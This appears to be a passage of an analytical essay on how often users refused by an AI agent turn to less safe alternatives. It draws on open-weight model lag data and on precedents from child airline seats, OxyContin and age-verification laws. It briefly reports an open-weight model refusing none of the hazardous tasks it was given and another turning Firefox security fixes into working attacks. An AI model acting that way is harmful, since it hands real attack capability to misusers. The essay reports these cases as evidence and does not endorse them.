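Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. By then the best closed model scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that the labs may have reached these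 scores earlier with private models, but this hardly matters for displacement, since a refused user can't use private models either.

The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. However, public test scores may overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions.

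None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, because they measure a lag in months and u is a share of usefulness. For tidying a folder of old files, a model from three months ago is probably as good as today's, so u is close to 1. For a task that only the newest model can do, u is zero until other models catch up, and refusing the task delays it. Suppose nobody can do the task elsewhere for six months, after which the displacement share is 0.4. The average share over the year is then 0.2, and the break-even catch rate is 0.404 rather than 0.303. Designers should therefore review a refusal as the alternatives improve.

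A less capable alternative doesn't necessarily do less harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, a few months behind its closed rivals on hacking and biology, refused none of the hazardous tasks it received. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. For deliberate misuse, a designer has good reason to set d near or above 1 even where u is lower.

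### Child seats on aircraft

People in other fields have argued about displacement for decades. One of the clearest cases is whether to require child seats on planes for American children under two, who may fly on a parent's lap. The seats would protect them in a crash, but their parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families could switch from flying to driving before a rule requiring child seats on planes did more harm than good. They estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year across 6.5 million boardings by young children. They assumed that each boarding a family gave up meant about 300 extra miles by road, with careful, sober drivers at 0.3 times the average risk. On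 these assumptions, a million such switches would cause about 2.0 road deaths and avoid about 0.8 deaths in the air. If every family switched, there would be roughly 7.5 more deaths a year, so the rule breaks even when about 5.4 percent of them switch.

The threshold rose to about 13 percent if the average distance was 200 miles, and fell to about 1 percent if the parents drove no more safely than anyone else. Newman and colleagues thought the threshold was unlikely to exceed 15 percent. They did not estimate how many families would switch, and they doubted that asking families would help, since their answers might not match what they would do.

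The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has estimated how many families would drive instead of fly if fares rose. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) assumed that a 45 percent rise in the average family's fare would lead a third of families to drive on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. This comes to 14 percent of families overall, and 72 additional deaths over ten years in the hope of saving one child. But the 14 percent is an assumption. The FAA considered one third plausible for short trips and scaled it down for longer ones, in line with the share of travellers who already go by road.

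The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which wanted the rule, objected to this. Its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) looked at what happened when people did stop flying. Between 2000 and 2002, domestic boardings fell by 8.3 percent, yet road deaths among children under five fell by 12.4 percent, from 539 to 472. The NTSB was right that the FAA had no data on how families behave, but its own comparison couldn't have revealed the effect the FAA projected. That projection amounts to about seven deaths a year among people of all ages, which is too few to detect beside a drop of 67 among small children that had other causes, including better use of car seats.

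The threshold is the most useful part of this dispute for the designer of an AI system, who can calculate it before measuring anyone's behaviour. If a precaution prevents very little harm, the added harm from a few percent of users switching to less safe alternatives can outweigh its benefit.

### A painkiller that was harder to misuse

In 2010, the maker of the prescription painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. The original released its dose over twelve hours, but people who crushed it got the whole dose at once. Over the next four years, misuse fell by about 40 percent, while heroin deaths more than tripled.

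Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states to find out whether the new OxyContin pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. The pill arrived everywhere at once, but it should have mattered more where more people had been misusing the old one. Before 2010, heroin deaths had similar levels and trends in states with high and low misuse. After 2010, they rose faster in the states with high misuse. Each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extending this to the whole country, they attribute up to 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013 to the new pill. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

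*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings on opioid policy as mixed and notes that some studies date the move to heroin to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise from 2007, but they argue that an earlier start doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. Their comparison between states is better evidence than a national before-and-after count, although it can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same states at the same time.

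The study measured only deaths, so for the number of people who switched drugs, Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had gone to heroin, which is about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. If that share of users switched to a substitute 4.3 times as deadly, the whole benefit of a precaution would be cancelled, even if everyone else stopped completely. A designer who learns that only a quarter of refused users go elsewhere should therefore also ask how dangerous the alternatives are.

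### Websites that blocked whole states

The closest parallel to an AI system that refuses requests may be the American state laws that require adult websites to check their visitors' ages. Several of the largest sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states. Users could then go to sites that ignored the law, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

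Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individual people's browsing. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the blocks:

- 50 hours were on sites that never restricted access
- 30 hours continued on blocked sites through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from blocked sites to sites that ignored the law
- 10 hours stopped

The blocks therefore affected 50 hours, and 40 of those continued by another route, so the displacement share was 0.8. In the reviewer example, a share that high would lower the break-even catch rate to 0.10. But the share is measured in hours rather than people, so heavy users count for more. It also covers all users, whereas the laws are meant to protect minors, who may find a VPN harder to pay for.

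Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches instead. In a design registered in advance, they compared each state that had an age-verification law with a weighted mix of states that didn't. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 percent, searches for the largest site that didn't comply were up 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent.

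The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so their similarity doesn't mean that nearly everyone moved from one site to the other. If both sites had started with 100 searches, the second would have gained 48 of the 51 that the first lost, or 94 percent. If the second had started with 40, it would have gained only about 19, or 38 percent of the first site's loss. The figures also measure searches rather than visits, although Lang and colleagues checked that the two had risen and fallen together in the past. Their study is good evidence of displacement, but Brown and colleagues' study is better evidence of its size.

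Neither figure applies to AI agents. Switching off approval prompts can be easier than setting up a VPN, while moving a company's work to a model it has to run itself is much harder.

### How to measure the share

A company that wants to know its own displacement share can introduce a stricter rule in stages, with some teams or regions getting it months before others. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the rule. The share is

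s = extra actions by less safe routes, compared with the waiting teams ÷ actions that the rule refused

If the rule leads to 1,000 refusals in a month and the teams under it carry out 180 more unreviewed actions than expected, s is 0.18. The company should randomize the order in which teams come under the rule where it can, because managers may otherwise start with the teams least likely to complain. It should also measure for more than a month, since people may try an alternative and come back, or take a while to find one.

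To measure the effect of delays, the company could randomly assign each user a wait of zero seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes before approval of a harmless, reversible action, then count the users in each group who switch the prompts off. This would only measure how people respond to delays, and a flat refusal may drive away more users or different ones.

Both methods fail if the company can see only its own product, because it can't distinguish users who give up from users who move to an unsupervised model. Both stop sending requests. Suppose that after a refusal, 10 percent of users switch off the checks and another 30 percent stop sending requests. The displacement share is then between 0.1 and 0.4. Narrowing this range requires following the same people across tools, as Brown and colleagues did with browsing. An employer could do this on computers it manages, with the employees'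 knowledge. If the true share is near 0.4, following about 370 refused users would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, at 95 percent confidence.

The designer may not need a precise estimate of s. If s is between 0.1 and 0.4, the break-even catch rate is between 30.3 and 45.5 percent. Throughout that range, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of bad actions is worth using, and one who catches 20 percent is worse than refusing. Finding out more about where the refused users went is useful only if the reviewer's catch rate is between 30.3 and 45.5 percent.

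### Reasons to doubt a high figure

A company that sells an AI agent benefits when people believe that refused users would only turn to something less safe. In the formula, a displacement share of 1 justifies releasing the product however careless the reviewer is. The dispute over child seats shows that displacement can go unmeasured for years. The FAA first raised diversion to the roads in 1985, and almost twenty years later the two agencies were still arguing about a share that neither had measured. An AI company that uses displacement to defend a weak safeguard should have to show measurements of it, preferably from someone with no stake in the answer.

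Having to switch tools also makes some people stop. A fifth of the blocked hours in Brown and colleagues' study didn't reappear anywhere, even though the alternatives were a few clicks away. Someone who has to set up a new tool before carrying out a foolish command has time to reconsider. The harm could fall by less than a fifth if those who persist are the most determined users, or by more if much of it comes from impulse or carelessness.

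The displacement share also depends on what other providers allow. In the age-verification study, 10 of the 50 blocked hours went to sites that ignored the law. If every site had complied and those users had given up, the share would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6. Britain's rule applies across the country. According to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, the regulator Ofcom reported that VPN use had declined since an early peak and that visits to pornography sites were down overall. This is weak evidence that a common rule leaves people fewer easy ways to avoid it, because Ofcom was defending a law that it enforces and people using a VPN may not show up as British visitors.

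Shared standards can reverse which policy is best. With a reviewer who catches 35 percent of bad actions, allowing is worth −0.31 per action. If rival companies will run anything without a check and s is 0.4, a company that refuses alone gets −0.40, so allowing does less harm. If all the companies agree to refuse, only open-weight models remain as an alternative, and s falls to 0.1. Refusing is then worth −0.10, which is better than allowing. The companies could therefore avoid about two thirds of the expected loss by refusing together, even though any one of them would make things worse by refusing alone. Companies can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an agreement will have the least effect on tasks that those models do well.
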